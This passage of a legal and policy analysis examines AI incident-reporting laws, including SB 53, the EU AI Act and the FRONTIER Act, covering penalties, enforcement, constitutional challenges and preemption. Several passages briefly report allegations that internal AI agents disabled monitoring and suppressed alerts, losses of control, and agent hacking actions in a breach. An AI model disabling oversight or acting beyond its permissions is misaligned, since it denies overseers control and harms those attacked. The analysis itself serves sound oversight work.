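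The act also doesn't specify how to count violations. A report that arrives 60 days late could be one violation or 60, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $60 million. A drafter who wants the penalty to matter to a large company could count each day separately, or set the maximum as a share of revenue, as the EU does. The EU's fines also apply when a company supplies incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, or refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model.

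A penalty for false statements may be more useful than one for silence. Under SB 53, the state can punish silence only if it proves that an event met the narrow definition of a reportable incident and that the developer had discovered it. For a false statement about catastrophic risk, the state can start by comparing what the company published with the company's records. The ban on false statements covers blog posts and interviews as well as formal filings, and it applies even when no reportable incident has occurred. Cruise's case is similar, since the regulator already knew about the crash and could check what the company had written.

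A company can comply with a ban on false statements by saying less. The ban therefore works best alongside a reporting form with specific questions, where a vague answer would leave an obvious gap.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no regulator had announced an enforcement action under SB 53 or over the EU's incident-reporting duties. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

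The first public complaint under SB 53 came in February and concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

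A company's duty to follow its framework means little if the company can interpret unclear promises in whatever way suits it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a statute could apply the same rule to frameworks.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited the public to send information. Bonta sued on 16 November, but under older laws. The complaint alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, including misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's testing. It asks for court-ordered changes, the return of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

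Here too, the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hacking actions in the Hugging Face breach, the maximum would be $44 million.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which took the passage from CyberScoop. OpenAI denies this and told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has. No court has ruled on the allegations.

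Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring, or could produce a fuller account of the breach through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could keep much of this private. The Federal Trade Commission is also conducting an industry-wide investigation, which could take years.

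One allegation shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance with SB 53. The Associated Press describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If an agent did this deceptively outside a test, the event might fall under SB 53's deception category. But incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

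### Judging a regime after a year

A regulator can start with a few measures, each of which needs some information from outside the developer.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known incidents reported | Incidents developers reported on time ÷ reportable incidents known from any source | Looks high if nobody else is searching |
| Time to detection | Median days from the event to the developer noticing it | Leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet |
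| Incidents first noticed by outsiders | Those incidents ÷ all known incidents | Falls if victims stop reporting |
| Fixes confirmed | Fixes an outsider has tested ÷ fixes the developer promised | Rewards easy promises |
| Repeated failures | Incidents with a cause the same developer had already reported | Depends on accurate descriptions of causes |

The share of known incidents reported says nothing about those that remain unknown. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A regulator can compare developers' reports with incidents that auditors and victims found independently:

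estimated total = (developers' reports × independent findings) ÷ incidents on both lists

If developers report 30 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, which leaves about 12 that neither group found. The estimate is probably too low, because the same conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists.

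A developer's statement that it has "strengthened safeguards" should not count as a confirmed fix until someone else has tried to get past them. The federal practices recommend replaying the agent's actions to check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The follow-up that GovAI recommends could include such a test, and GovAI also recommends sharing the lessons across the industry.

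California could publish most of these figures as industry totals in its annual reports. To calculate the time to detection, it would first have to add the date of discovery to its incident form.

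## Making the duty survive legal challenge

A developer can ask a court to block a reporting duty. In the United States, it can argue that the duty forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets, exceeds the agency's powers or conflicts with federal law. The speech argument is the most dangerous, because a disclosure law consists mostly of orders to tell somebody something.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right of people and companies to stay silent as well as to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to mandatory disclosures.

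Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what somebody says. The government must have a compelling interest and the law must be narrowly tailored to it, and the government rarely wins. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, also called the *Central Hudson* test, to commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with a business transaction. The government then needs a substantial interest, and its law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

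The easiest test for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), and most laws judged under it survive. In that case, the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome.

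Courts now apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures to fewer laws. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions, because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, still upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation the following year. But courts have since blocked cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in fried food, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A developer could make the same argument about catastrophic risk from AI.

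Courts can also strike down a factual reporting requirement because its wording is loaded. After Congress told listed companies to investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the SEC required some of them to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that declaration but left the rest of the reporting rule in place. The court limited *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels, and it objected that the phrase made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. Other courts apply *Zauderer* more widely.

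The Ninth Circuit blocked two California reporting laws in 2024. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar categories chosen by the state. The court applied strict scrutiny but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online services to report on the risks they posed to children, and the court objected that this made companies "opine" on those risks. It held that the First Amendment applied despite California's argument that the reports would go to the attorney general in confidence.

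### The two rulings that matter most for AI

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority let California require large companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these disclosures as commercial speech because investors use them, and it credited studies finding that companies subject to mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. But it held that California probably could not require companies to disclose their suppliers' and customers' emissions or the financial risks of climate change.

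The risk reports are the closer parallel to AI law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and make value judgments about how climate change should affect their strategy. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that one judge would also have blocked all the emissions reporting, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. The ruling is preliminary, and the parties had until 23 November to seek a rehearing, so the docket is worth checking before relying on it.

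*X.AI v. Bonta* is the only one of these cases about AI. xAI is challenging AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. In extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help people choose between models, for instance by showing whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He therefore treated them as commercial speech, but applied *Central Hudson* instead of the easier *Zauderer* test. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though it had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

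Bernal also rejected, for now, the argument that the law was too vague to obey. The statute lists what to include in a "high-level summary," though the phrase may be unclear by itself. SB 53 has no such list for "loss of control," so a developer facing a penalty could make a stronger vagueness argument there.

xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared skeptical of its case at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosure. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger other transparency laws. A ruling for California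 would help with factual duties but might not settle whether the state can make developers publish risk assessments, because AB 2013 does not ask for any.

### Which duties are most exposed

| Duty | What the developer must state | Closest comparison | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure sent in confidence | A number about its own operations | A company's own emissions | Low |
| Incident report | Past events, and why they qualify | Own emissions for the events; *NetChoice* for the judgment | Low to moderate |
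| Published safety framework | Its policies on topics the state lists | Existing policies in *X Corp.* | Moderate |
| Published opinion about catastrophic risk | A prediction about a disputed danger | Climate-risk reports | High |

The Ninth Circuit upheld the emissions figures partly because investors could use them, but investors would not see a compute figure filed confidentially. California would have to justify the requirement by its own need for the figure, for example to determine which companies the statute covers. That should be enough, since governments could hardly apply tax or safety laws without collecting basic facts, but the legislature should state the reason in the statute.

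A reporting duty is harder to defend in court when it requires developers to draw a legal or moral conclusion. Under the deception category in SB 53, for example, a developer has to explain why an event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Whether a model entered a network without permission is a question of fact. The definition that engineers can apply most quickly is therefore also the easiest to defend.

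SB 53's requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is the duty most vulnerable to challenge. California can argue that the assessments concern the developer's own product, that the developer has already made them, and that the statute does not tell it what to conclude. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it might still ask why the state could not read the assessments in confidence. A drafter can prepare for this with a fallback clause requiring developers to send the regulator any assessment that a court says they need not publish. The statute should also state that the other duties remain in force if a court strikes one down. SB 253, the emissions law, has such a clause, but the Ninth Circuit still sent the question of what survives back to the trial court.

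Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. Legislators also need evidence. In *Sanchez*, California claimed that emissions reports would prevent misleading advertising, but the court rejected that reason because the record did not support it. Nobody has measured whether disclosure makes frontier AI safer, so a legislature should at least document what it could not learn under voluntary reporting. It could start with the months that passed before governments heard about several of the 2026 incidents.

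### Trade secrets and takings

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and a trade secret can be property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned research that Monsanto had given the EPA to get its pesticides approved. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets in such research. The Supreme Court held that disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Disclosing later submissions could not, because Congress had warned companies what the agency might disclose and Monsanto had submitted its research anyway to sell its products.

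Warning companies that their information may be published does not always prevent a court from finding a taking. Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the law as a taking, although the companies knew the terms.

xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had not described its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A company in this position has to explain to a judge what it wants to hide,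 though courts can seal the papers.

SB 53 is less exposed because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish and their incident reports stay confidential. For a registry of training runs, *Monsanto* suggests deciding before the first filing which fields the government will publish and when. If the statute promises confidentiality for planned compute and a later law makes the old figures public, developers will have a much stronger claim than if the statute had announced publication from the start.

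### Relying on an older statute

A legislature can give an agency any power to require reports that the Constitution allows, but a president acting alone has to rely on an existing law. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act as the basis for a duty to report training runs.

The Defense Production Act allows the president to collect information needed to administer it, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey industries that supply the military. Supporters of the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order could argue that the government cannot know whether the AI industry will meet defense needs without knowing what it is building and whether the models are reliable. Critics argued that Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain goods, and that permanent quarterly reports on the safety of commercial products amount to regulation. The Act's text supports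 a single survey better than a permanent reporting system, though it does not clearly rule out permanent reporting. No court decided the question before President Trump revoked the order. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically, so a duty based on it could lapse.

Two Supreme Court decisions have made old statutes riskier to rely on. Under the major questions doctrine, applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could license AI models. Requiring a few companies to file reports is a much smaller step than licensing, so the doctrine may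 not apply, but a drafter who can get a new statute passed has no reason to rely on an old one.

The government has used other old laws more forcefully. In June 2026 it relied on export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then withdrew the models from all users to avoid accidentally violating the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. An old statute can thus stop a release even when it fits the problem badly.

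### The federal campaign against state AI laws

A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. An executive order cannot do this by itself, so the Trump administration has pressured the states by other means.

In December 2025, the president signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws, according to CSIS.

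Congress had already rejected broader preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The two main proposals of 2026 would create federal duties in exchange for preemption.

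| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws replaced | Laws on how developers build models, including AB 2013, for three years | Frontier laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
| State laws preserved | Rules on the use of AI; civil rights, labor and consumer privacy law | General laws; rules for businesses that deploy AI; protection of minors; states' own AI purchases |
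| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Main additions | Audits every six months; whistleblower protection; $300 million for the federal AI center | Public registry; audits or continuing assessment for larger developers; emergency orders |
| Status in December 2026 | A discussion draft, since divided into separate bills | A House bill still under revision |

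Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Several of the bills they drew from it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reported in September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in November and a combined vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The state laws remain in force in the meantime.

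The FRONTIER Act would displace the reporting duties of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Its own duty is broader in one way, because developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But the July text omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections and gives officials no power to demand documents.

American Action Forum points out that the line between building and using a model could be hard to draw under either proposal, because development continues after release. A state rule about an update to a released model could count as a preempted rule about development or a permitted rule about use.

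The July text also has no clause linking preemption to the federal duties. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a court could strike down the bill's transparency requirements. The ban on state transparency laws might then remain, and nobody would have to publish anything. A one-sentence clause ending preemption for any duty that a court blocks could prevent this.

### The power to stop a model

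The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines at about the same scale as California does. An order could cover development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing where the government had to prove its case, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed.

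Each violation could cost up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation, so ignoring a 45-day order could cost up to $450 million. Deliberate violations would be crimes.

The FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure, because a report of an alarming incident could lead to a shutdown. Under SB 53, a company that files such a report keeps control of its model. The FRONTIER Act would give officials a way to act on what they read, but it would also give developers another reason to word their reports cautiously. Only the outside verifiers of the very largest developers would have to refer a danger to the secretary, and they would have 72 hours to do so. An incident report from any other developer might go no further than the official who received it.

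The emergency power would also limit the government. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so a future administration could not repeat the June 2026 export order on those grounds.

### How EU law differs

European companies also have rights to free expression, to property, and to conduct a business. But EU courts usually weigh these rights against the public interest and ask whether a rule is proportionate, instead of choosing a test based on the type of speech. A duty to report safety information is therefore easier to defend in the EU than in the United States.

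The EU's trade secrets directive allows laws that require companies to disclose information in the public interest, and the AI Act requires officials to protect the information they receive. The AI Act also applies directly in every member state and limits the rules they can add, so the EU has already settled much of what Congress is still debating.

Companies have a limited privilege against self-incrimination under EU law but none under American law. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's highest court held that the Commission can make a company hand over facts and documents in a competition case but cannot make it admit to breaking the law. A European incident form should therefore require a developer to describe what its model did, and officials should decide whether the developer broke the law.

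### Is a procedural law safer in court?

Legislators may choose a procedural law partly because they expect it to attract fewer lawsuits than a substantive one, and in some respects they are right. A company that has to file a report can keep training and selling its models, so it has less reason to sue than one that needs a license. Mark and Scher warn that a licensing system would raise questions about prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens) and about the procedure owed to a company that is refused a license, though they expect courts to allow licensing if Congress writes the law carefully. A reporting duty mostly avoids these questions. An agency can also change a reporting form more easily than a technical standard that companies have spent millions of dollars to meet.

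A rule that regulates conduct directly is often safer from a compelled-speech challenge than a disclosure duty. A law that makes developers encrypt their model weights, or disconnect dangerous tests from the internet, does not require them to say anything. Courts generally uphold such laws if the legislature had a rational reason for them. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit even named direct regulation of emissions as a less restrictive alternative to California's climate-risk reports, so the state had a weaker case even though it had chosen the milder measure for business.

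Some substantive rules lack this advantage. A rule about what a model may say, or whether a researcher may publish an algorithm, would raise its own speech problems. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not weights, though the courts have not settled the question.

Compelled-speech law therefore gives a drafter another reason to require testing. A state could order a developer to publish its view of the catastrophic risk from a model's hacking ability, or to run a specified hacking test and report the score. The second requirement interferes more with how the company works, but a court would be more likely to uphold it.
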